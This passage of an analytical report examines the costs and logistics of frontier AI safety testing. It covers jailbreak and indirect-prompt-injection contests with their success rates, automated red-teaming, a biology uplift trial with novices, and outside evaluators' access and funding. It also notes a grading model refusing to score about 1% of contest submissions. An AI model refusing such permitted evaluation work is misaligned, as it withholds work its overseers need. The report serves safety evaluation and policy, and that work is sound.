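Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, spreads the cost over several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes its agent contest of March and April 2025, whose sponsors included AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 22 models included several that their developers had not yet released. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later contest, which covered attacks hidden in material that an agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page.

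| Programme | People | Effort | Prize money | Calculated here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, two-month bounty | 183 | over 3,000 hours | up to $15,000 offered for a universal jailbreak, none found | 16 hours per person |
| Anthropic, public demonstration | 339 | about 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid | 11 hours per person |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 pool | $2.80 per successful attack |
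| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 272,000 attempts | $40,000 pool | $4.60 per successful attack |

The two Gray Swan prize pools come to about $7,800 and $3,100 per model. These sums leave out much of the cost, because the organisers also had to write more than 40 scenarios for each contest, run the models and judge the submissions. In the 2025 contest, automated judges made the first decision and AISI's experts were available to hear appeals. Gray Swan says on its website that it has distributed over $350,000 in rewards to a community of more than 6,600 people.

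The head counts also overstate how much talent a contest attracts. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. Doubling the prize money may therefore attract many more beginners but only a few more experts.

A safer model costs more to test because attackers need more attempts to find each weakness. In their data, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or about one in 200, and in 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about one in 12. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the contest ended. There was no sign that the attackers were running out of weaknesses to find, so the organisers stopped because of the schedule rather than the state of the models.

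Gray Swan has turned the later contest into a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August. Regular rounds give developers new attacks without a separate recruitment drive for each model.

### What automated attackers can take over

Software can produce attacks far faster than people can. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a case study in which one operator stated the goals in plain language and an agent chose, ran and scored the attacks. The agent carried out 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours, or nearly 2,600 trials an hour. The people in Anthropic's demonstration managed about 80 chats an hour. According to the paper, the tool cuts weeks of work to hours, but the paper promotes that tool,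 and the target was Llama Scout, an older model from Meta. The speed is believable, but it gives little indication of whether the tool would find a serious weakness in a well-defended frontier model.

Automation is most useful for retesting. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, against jailbreaks from earlier testing, then ran new rounds with its own automated attackers. Automated tests often build on what human testers found. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from human testers, had GPT-4 write many variations and used a second automated check to score the results. Gray Swan's contests produced sets of 4,700 and 2,679 selected attacks, at about $37 and $15 in prize money per attack. Testers can rerun these attacks on new models. Attacks from the 2025 contest also worked on models that were not part of it.

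Such collections quickly become outdated, because developers train against known attacks while attackers invent new ones. Dziemian and colleagues' main reason for repeating the contest is that some defences stopped every attack when first tested but then failed against attackers who adapted.

Anthropic used both kinds of test on its filters. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This measured the improvement well, but it couldn't show whether a determined person would find a single method that worked on every question, as someone did in the public demonstration.

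People also have to check the automated judges. The grading model in Anthropic's demonstration refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic's staff had to decide which of the four winning methods were universal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes manual work as still critical for finding new kinds of attack. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) favours combining manual and automated testing, partly because human testers are inconsistent and miss things too. Automation will probably save routine hours, which are not the expensive part of a weapons expert's contribution.

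### Do experts cost money or time?

The evidence suggests that expert fees are trivial, but it doesn't establish that the experts' availability decides how long testing takes. GPT-4's expert fees of $50,000 to $200,000 are well below the $800,000 to $2.3 million calculated earlier for a suite of 50 long tasks. Even if all 50 experts had worked 40 hours, they would have had to charge $400 an hour for their fees to reach $800,000.

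The developer's own staff probably cost more than the experts. One GPT-4 tester described the OpenAI team as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work". At the salaries METR advertises, five employees working on a campaign for six months would cost $625,000 to $1.1 million. Five is an assumption, but even two would cost $250,000 to $450,000, which is still more than the experts.

The claim about availability is weaker. An expert who spent the full 40 hours on GPT-4 over six months worked about an hour and a half a week. The 50 experts together worked at most 2,000 hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. OpenAI spent most of those months making new versions and repairs. A GPT-4o tester told Sherwood News that a new version arrived every few weeks, five or six in three months. In both campaigns, waiting for the model seems to have taken more time than waiting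 for experts.

With only a week or two before launch, the experts' availability matters much more. Professors and security researchers have other jobs, and few can free up 40 hours at short notice. Recruitment also takes time. OpenAI accepted applications for its GPT-5 bounty for three weeks before testing began in September 2025. The model had been released the month before, so the bounty could not delay its launch, but three weeks of recruitment before a release could cause a delay.

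Developers can do some of this in advance. Anthropic tested new filters on models that were already public, so the attackers didn't have to wait for the next model. OpenAI's permanent programme keeps a group of vetted people who have already signed the agreements. Neither arrangement shortens the time an attack takes. Anthropic's filters held for the first five days of the public demonstration, and all four winners broke through on the sixth or seventh.

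## Human uplift studies: design, duration and cost

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It tests whether a beginner could put the model's answers to use, and whether they would have managed just as well with a search engine. Red-teaming can't show either of these, because it tests what skilled people can get out of a model.

### How a trial works

Experimenters recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about, often novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group uses ordinary resources such as search engines and online textbooks, and the other group also gets the model. Graders who don't know who had the model check each result against criteria fixed in advance. Because assignment is random, the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance, so if one group does much better, the model is the likely reason.

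Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose reporting the result as a ratio:

*U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it*

A ratio of 2 means the model doubles people's performance. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and experimenters should treat the model as having given people an ability they lacked. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether the people add anything. This condition is easy to arrange for a written task, but laboratory work would require a robot.

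Experimenters can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. Success on the harmless task doesn't always predict success on the real one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating tasks on features such as required expertise, duration and materials, then testing by experiment whether results from one task apply to others with similar ratings. This method is still a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

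### The 2025 laboratory trial

The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested whether language models help novices with the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Most of the team work for Active Site, a research nonprofit.

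The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The team then randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. The team gave them objectives, an equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no protocols or technical instruction.

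The three core tasks, done in sequence, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate on its own. Participants also measured small volumes of liquid as a warm-up and RNA as a final exercise. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' work before the graders saw it.

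Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The rates for single tasks below come from the team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
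| Molecular cloning (assembling DNA) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The gap in cell culture came closest. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who met the requirement to attend nearly all of the sessions, the gap in cell culture was significant. The model group also finished that task about six days earlier.

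Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled all five in one statistical model. They estimated that language models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about a quarter to an increase to just over two and a half times. The team hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but both make a very large effect unlikely.

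Models already outscored experts on several biology tests when the trial began, so many experts had expected them to help novices more. There are some possible explanations in the participants' logs. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the model group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image for the model to examine. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, but Hong and colleagues think that better-trained users might have benefited more from the same models.

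### What the trial paid for

The team has not published a budget, but its account of the methods shows where the money went.

| Item | What the trial used |
|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people for up to 156 hours each, paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study |
| Laboratory | Equipment and materials at biosafety level 2 (for moderately hazardous organisms), two shifts a day, separate spaces for the two groups |
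| Safety and ethics | An ethics board, a biosafety committee, a ten-member advisory board, safety officers on site |
| Grading | Blinded staff, two sample couriers, DNA sequencing within 24 hours |
| Model access | At most 1.4 million tokens per person |

Hong and colleagues don't give the hourly rate. At an assumed $20, wages for the full 156 hours would come to about $477,000 before bonuses. Model access cost far less. Even if all 77 people had used as many tokens as the heaviest user, the tokens would have cost about $8,000 at Claude Opus 4.1's output price of $75 per million.

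The money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from two charities, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, which announced the grant, doesn't give the amount. The same four companies and several charities fund a research pool of more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, but the Forum doesn't say whether the grant came from that pool. Developers probably paid part of the cost through the Forum, and six of them, including Meta and Amazon, lent staff to help with design and operations.

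Tax records give a rough idea of what the trial cost. Active Site appears to be the working name of Panoplia Laboratories, a small nonprofit in Cambridge that hosts the trial's data. A company profile, MTEC's *Panoplia Laboratories*, lists a study of language models and laboratory novices among its products. Siviq, which publishes figures from charities' tax returns, shows revenue of $2.26 million and expenses of $1.05 million for the whole organisation in the year it labels 2025. Siviq labels the previous return 2024 but Lucido Data's *Panoplia Laboratories Inc* labels it 2023, so the accounting year seems to straddle two calendar years, and the latest one may have closed before the trial ended. The $1.05 million could leave out much of the trial and include other work. A total of $1 million to $3 million would fit these records and the estimated wages, but that is a guess.

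### How many people a clear answer needs

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group because their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were near 6%. Active Site points out that at that level, one or two lucky participants can change the result.

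The chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect exists, is called its power. For 80% power, each group needs roughly

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power. For a rise from 6% to 12%, this gives 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0036, or about 350 people per group. The trial would need 700 people, 4.6 times as many as it had. By Hong and colleagues' own calculation, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

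The table applies the formula to other cases, with wages for 156 hours at the assumed $20 an hour. All the numbers are calculated here except those from the trial's own plan, which tested only for an improvement.

| Success without and with the model | Power | People per group | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% (the trial's plan) | 90% | 75 | $470,000 |
| 6% and 12% | 80% | 350 | $2.2 million |
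| 6% and 8.4% (1.4 times) | 80% | 1,800 | $11 million |
| 6% and 12% | 95% | 585 | $3.7 million |
| 6% and 30% (5 times) | 95% | 60 | $370,000 |

The cost of laboratory space and materials would also grow with the number of people, while task design and ethics review would cost about the same. The total for 700 people would therefore be somewhat less than 4.6 times the original. In the same laboratory, 700 people would need five rounds of eight weeks, or 40 weeks without a break. Finishing in eight weeks would require a laboratory nearly five times as large, with the staff to supervise it.

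Developers would also release new models during a 40-week trial. Even in eight weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the team gave participants both. In a longer trial, experimenters would have to either keep the original models and end with outdated results, or add new ones as they came out and report an average over several generations.

Making the tasks easier, or giving people longer, would reduce the number of participants needed. If 20% of the internet group could finish, detecting a doubling to 40% in the model group would take only about 78 people per group. But extra weeks add to the wages, and success at an easier task is weaker evidence that someone could build a virus. Hong and colleagues also counted progress through the smaller steps of each task, and the model group was ahead on 21 of 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results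 would be, because someone who fails an early step also fails the later ones.

Whether the trial was too small depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. To detect a fivefold increase with that power, 60 people per group are enough, and the trial had more. A developer who considers a doubling dangerous needs almost ten times as many. The right threshold depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm one success would do, so statistics can't determine it.

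### Faster substitutes

Most developers use quicker methods before a launch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) says that automated benchmarks take days, and that tests of "bottlenecks" (the skills that experts think hold attackers back) take a few days to a couple of weeks once testers have the model. Bottleneck tests can combine automated questions, red-teaming and small controlled trials.

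In the short trials that developers report in system cards, participants usually write a plan instead of doing laboratory work. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public studies of harmful tasks, and none of those for which they could find the number of participants had more than 100. One Anthropic trial had 24 people in groups of eight. In another, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the control group on plans for acquiring a bioweapon. Graded plans give more information than a pass or fail, so these trials can use fewer people. The results are still unstable, as the score ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 2.1 in its own system card but 1.5 when Anthropic used it as a comparison for Claude 4.

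Vaccaro and colleagues give no prices, but participants are cheap at this scale. Thirty people working two eight-hour days would cost $9,600 at $20 an hour, or $48,000 at the $100 an hour that GPT-4's expert testers earned. However, writing a plan is a task that language models do well, and it leaves out the hands-on work that most people failed at in the laboratory.

Expert grading needs no participants. Google, for example, asked specialists to judge its models' answers to 50 questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If each answer took half an hour to grade, at $100 an hour, one grader would cost $2,500. Grading shows whether the answers are accurate, but without a control group, it can't show how much the model adds to what people could find elsewhere.

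Knowledge tests cost even less. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the Forum helped to fund, has 322 questions about solving problems in virus research, some with laboratory photographs. One run with five attempts per question and 5,000 tokens per attempt would cost about $600 at $75 per million tokens.

| Method | Time for one model | Rough price | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
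| Knowledge test | Days | $600 in tokens | Whether a novice can ask the right questions and use the answers |
| Expert-graded answers | Days to a couple of weeks | $2,500 per grader | What people could do without the model |
| Written-planning trial | Days to a couple of weeks, with participants ready | $9,600 to $48,000 in wages | Practical skill |
| Laboratory trial | Eight weeks, plus recruitment and analysis | Perhaps $1 million to $3 million | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the steps together |

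The prices of the first three are calculated from the assumptions above and leave out design work and the developer's own staff.

Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and similar benchmarks, yet those models gave novices little measurable help with the full sequence. A high score is therefore weak evidence of uplift, but a low score is more informative, because a model that can't answer an expert's questions is unlikely to guide a beginner through the work. Developers can use these cheap tests to clear weak models, but the tests are least useful for frontier models, which already score well.

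Human trials are easier to arrange in cybersecurity because participants need only computers. Meta tested 62 of its own staff on a hacking challenge, both with and without AI. This design needs fewer people because each participant serves as their own control. It would work poorly in the laboratory, where someone who has learned to grow cells with a model's help can't unlearn it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes two forthcoming studies that compare people with and without AI, one on cybersecurity operations and one on industrial control systems.

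### Trials on a separate schedule from launches

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. By then Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of the wait was deliberate, because an advisory board of biosafety and national security experts had to review the findings and decide whether and when to release them. A developer who commissioned a trial could act on the results before publication, but a trial of this design would still take at least eight weeks, compared with a couple of weeks for the developer's usual tests.

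The Frontier Model Forum calls human uplift studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that running one for every model would be feasible or even informative. It suggests running them periodically to measure the risk from AI models in general, then applying the findings to representative models. Vaccaro and colleagues worry that a full trial at every stage of development would halt testing. A trial scheduled separately from model releases still costs money but doesn't delay any launch.

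The results always describe an older model, so periodic trials can justify adding safeguards more easily than removing them. If novices had gained a lot from the models of mid-2025, a developer could reasonably assume that a stronger successor would help them at least as much, and could keep its safeguards in place without another trial. A finding of little uplift is harder to apply to the next model, which may help novices much more. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because AI tools built for biology have improved since and people are becoming better at using them.

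A developer can also avoid waiting for the results by preparing for the worst one in advance. The Forum describes companies that apply safeguards strong enough for any plausible outcome, release the model to a limited group and continue detailed testing in parallel. If the model turns out to give little uplift, the company will have restricted legitimate users unnecessarily.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting uplift between trials. A statistical model fitted to past trials would relate changes in benchmark scores to changes in uplift, and would then estimate *U* for a new model from its scores alone. Developers would run a human trial only as a spot check or when the forecast passed a set limit. The nine public studies provide far too little data to fit a formula with several benchmarks, since they cover several different tasks and four of them report no ratio.

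Active Site planned a second novice study for 2026, according to *Active Site*, a page describing projects for fellows of the research training programme MATS. No results were public by early October. The group also wants to use the records of real participants to build a simulated laboratory, in which a person or an AI agent chooses a step and gets the outcome that similar participants got. Running the simulation with a new model at release could give a quick estimate of uplift and show which questions deserve another physical trial. It would be least reliable for a model that helped people in a way no earlier participant had experienced, such as by watching their work on video and correcting it as they went.

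## Outside evaluators and government institutes: budgets, access and who pays

A developer can run almost all of the tests described so far by itself. But it has a product to sell, so customers and governments have good reason to want a second opinion from an external evaluator, which can be a company, a nonprofit or a government body. The evaluator needs staff and computing power, and the developer has to give outsiders access to a valuable unreleased model.

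### How an outside test works

The developer and the evaluator start with an agreement. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists a nondisclosure agreement, an engagement letter and rules on what the evaluator may do as legal documents that can protect the developer. Government institutes sign agreements that cover more than one test. In 2026 the US federal testing centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

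Charnock and colleagues recommend security measures that other industries already use with auditors, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and reading rooms in the developer's offices for the most sensitive documents.

The developer then gives evaluators one of three levels of access to the model. With black-box access, they can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the option to train the model further. Most evaluators get black-box access, often to a version with some safeguards switched off. Evaluators also need a computing allowance, and answers from the developer's staff about the model's training data, standing instructions and earlier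 test results.

After testing, the developer usually sees the findings first. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent Anthropic summaries of their initial results, which Anthropic tried to reproduce. Before an evaluator's report is published, the developer checks it for confidential information and may remove some of it.

### What eight developers allowed

The Future of Life Institute compared outside testing of 2025 models at eight companies, using published documents and the companies' survey answers.

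| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access given | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI, Apollo Research | Not stated | Early versions of the model | Testers may publish after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | A version without refusal training or filters | OpenAI must approve reports based on access before release |
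| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Over 3 weeks, at most 5 | Black-box, filters off | Google's staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Unnamed | Over 5 weeks | A version without refusal training or filters | Testers may publish after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government research academy | Not stated | A version without refusal training or filters | Testers may publish freely after release |

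The institute found no mention of outside testing for the models of Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. xAI reported more than five weeks, but that figure is harder to check because it comes from xAI's own survey answer and xAI didn't name its testers. Anthropic named its testers, so a reader can ask them what they did with the time.

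Google DeepMind's arrangement gives the company the most control over the result. The testers choose their own methods, but Google's experts rate how serious the findings are and write them up. METR was able to publish its full report on GPT-5, although OpenAI had the final say on the excerpts in OpenAI's system card. Anyone who tests GPT-5 after release, using only public access, can publish without asking OpenAI.

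### One connection for several testers

Some testers complained to Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get. They often have to share a single connection to the model with other testing organisations, and the developer limits how much text can pass through it. They soon reach the limit and can't finish large tests before launch.

A calculation shows how badly a shared limit and a short window combine. AISI's suite of 71 hacking tasks, described earlier, uses at most 17.75 billion tokens per model. Suppose the developer caps the connection at one million tokens a minute, an invented but round figure:

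- one tester alone: 17.75 billion ÷ 1 million = 17,750 minutes, or about 12 days
- three testers with suites of the same size: about 37 days
- the speed one tester would need to finish in five days: about 2.5 million tokens a minute

A tester with five days and a third of that connection could use only 2.4 billion tokens, about 14% of the maximum. It would have to drop tasks, make fewer attempts or stop each attempt early. More money wouldn't help, because the developer sets the limit.

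Raising the limit would use some of the developer's computing capacity, but it is probably the cheapest improvement available, because nobody has to write a new task or delay a launch. Google DeepMind already gives each testing partner a separate quota, higher than what its business customers get, and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it sets no limit.

### What the developer spends

The developer's largest expense may be its own engineers' time. They set up accounts, keep the test version running, explain odd results and fix faults that make the model look weaker than it is. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may have few people experienced in this work, and that those people may have no time for it. The same engineers are probably often busy preparing the launch.

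No developer has published what it spends on this support. If one liaison officer and two engineers spent four weeks on an outside test, at the salaries METR advertises, their time would cost $58,000 to $104,000. Nine such teams for GPT-5 would cost $520,000 to $935,000. The true figure is probably lower, because one team can support several testers at once.

Special versions of the model add to the cost. The developer has to make a version that doesn't refuse requests and run it separately from the public product, with tighter security, because a thief could use it for the attacks the tests cover. Deeper access also brings other risks, since evaluators with grey-box access can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and a firm that tests for several developers may unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another.

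Technical tools could reduce these risks. A secure enclave, for example, is a protected computing environment where evaluators can analyse a model without being able to copy it. But Charnock and colleagues say that current enclaves need every party to be online at once, and that such tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale. For now, white-box access probably means more work for the developer's security staff.

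### Who pays, and what they can influence

Google DeepMind pays its outside testers for their time, the only payment the Future of Life Institute's comparison records. The comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI paid Apollo Research. Developers also pay commercial firms such as Haize Labs, which have a conflict of interest because they need repeat business.

METR, a nonprofit, has paid for expensive work such as its human baselines itself, but even an evaluator that funds itself needs developers to give it access to their models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks the short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all result from this.

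If Chan is right, changing who pays would solve only part of the problem. Even if a charity covered every evaluator's costs, a developer could still deny access to the one that wrote the harshest report. Without any explicit threat, an evaluator that expects to need access again in three months has a reason to phrase its conclusions gently, and readers can't tell whether it did.

Taxpayers fund government institutes, so the institutes don't need fees from developers. They still depend on developers' goodwill, and in the US and Britain they test under voluntary agreements. They also depend on politicians, as the American centre has found.

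### The American centre's $10 million

The US centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official NIST page now lists its name as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The widely repeated figure of $10 million a year for the centre comes from the federal budget agreed in January 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the official wording, which gives the centre "up to $10,000,000" out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, so the figure is a ceiling. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, cited the same amount in April in a letter with 25 other organisations that asked Congress for more. The figure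 also appears in a November news report, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. That brings its funding for 2026 to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A bill in Congress would raise its regular budget to $20 million, and a larger draft bill would authorise $100 million.

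Besides testing models before release, the centre writes guidelines, helps industry develop standards, assesses foreign AI systems and looks for hidden weaknesses in them, coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, and represents the US abroad, according to NIST's page. It also takes part in the government's voluntary review of new models, which can take up to 30 days.

Ten million dollars would pay for few tests at the prices in earlier sections. One suite of 50 long tasks and one laboratory trial with novices would together cost perhaps $1.8 million to $5.3 million, or about a fifth to a half of the appropriation. Running the 71-task hacking suite on ten models could add between $150,000 and $4.4 million, depending on the price per token, unless the developers supply the computing free. The centre would also have to pay its staff.

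Dividing the centre's budget by the number of models it tested would give a misleading price per model, even if the number were known. Outsiders can't easily count the models because the centre was told to stop publishing its assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that White House officials gave the instruction in June 2026. The centre still tested models internally.

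The centre's independence from the White House has shrunk in other ways. In April, the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing the news site The Information, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the industry. Without published assessments, it is hard for outsiders to tell which side is right.

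### Britain's larger institute

Two press comparisons suggest that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million, and they agree closely enough to make that range plausible. The Associated Press puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer says that AISI has almost six times the American centre's funding, which implies just under $90 million if the comparison uses the $15 million figure.

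Transformer also says that AISI has more than three times as many staff, without giving a headcount. On these ratios, AISI has up to twice as much money per employee. It may spend some of the extra money on the large amounts of computing its tests use.

In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI ($156 million at an assumed $1.30 to the pound). AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the announcement without saying what period the money covers. It would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or almost triple it if meant for a single year.

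DSIT, the British department responsible for AISI, says in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. That is a running total, so it can't be compared with one year's budget. The budget also pays for research, such as AISI's studies of how token limits affect scores, and for its report on trends in frontier AI.

AISI's results are more visible than those of CAISI, the American centre. According to Transformer, the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's larger budget is one likely reason, but CAISI may have reported findings to developers privately.

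Britain's government also has a growing relationship with the companies that AISI tests. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits and access for a new national biosecurity initiative, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade association techUK. None of this goes to AISI, but it would be worth more than the institute's new funding, and it may make ministers less willing to quarrel with the two companies.

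### What the EU asks of developers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets the most detailed official terms for outside testing. Signing it is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means that their advanced capabilities could cause serious, large-scale harm.

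Appendix 3.4 sets out what every evaluation team should get, whether it works for the developer or not:

- suitable access to the model, including its internals and the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate
- information such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and past test results
- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests
- enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, along with staff and engineering support

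The final text sets no minimum number of days, but it gives "at least 20 business days", or four weeks, as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This period includes designing the tests and analysing the results, so an evaluator with a finished test could need the model for less time. Less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 still falls far short of the example. OpenAI gave GPT-5 testers at most three weeks, which would also fall far short unless they did much of the work before or after that access.

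Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent evaluators and commits developers to using such evaluators in addition to their own teams, with two exceptions. Developers don't need an independent evaluator for a model that is similar to, and no riskier than, one already judged safe. They are also exempt if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the model's risks are acceptable.

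Developers also agree not to store or study the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission. Otherwise, a developer could train its next model on a private set of test questions, even by accident, and the evaluator would have to write new ones.

The Code therefore puts the computing and engineering costs of outside tests on the developer. It doesn't set a fee for the evaluators' own work or specify who should pay it. Smaller companies may ask the EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules, for support or resources.

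### The industry's objection

Industry opposed much of this while the Code was still a draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that giving evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing and "non-restrictive" access would go far beyond current norms, under which developers admitted a few selected testers subject to strict security and confidentiality rules. The paper is unsigned, so it is unclear from the text whose costs it describes.

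It proposed relying on methods that work after release and don't need special access, such as independent research, bug bounties and a procedure for reporting faults. These would be much cheaper for developers and do find real weaknesses, but too late to affect the decision to release the model.

The final appendices require "adequate" access, a softer term than "non-restrictive", and keep the provisions for time, computing and engineering support. They still leave a lot to interpretation, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. A minor update might need only black-box access and basic information, while a model with a large jump in capability would need grey-box access and much more information. White-box access would be for step changes in capability, or for cases where release depends on the test results.

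In reply to the security objection, they say that banks, drug companies and other industries already let outsiders inspect sensitive material. To save staff time, they suggest appointing a single liaison officer for each evaluation and using standard terms so that the two sides don't negotiate from scratch. Both ideas are sensible and inexpensive. Standard terms would probably save the most time, since legal negotiation can use up days that the testers need.

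They also argue that since companies often accept outside tests that no law requires, the benefits of wider access may outweigh the costs. This is less convincing, because companies have volunteered only for limited access, often for short periods, and may not gain from opening up their models' internals for a month. The better argument for deeper access is that the public bears much of the risk if a test misses something, so the decision shouldn't depend only on the developer's own costs and benefits.

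### Evaluators inside the company

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different arrangement in which outside testers, called embedded evaluators, work within the developer. He committed Anthropic to hosting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

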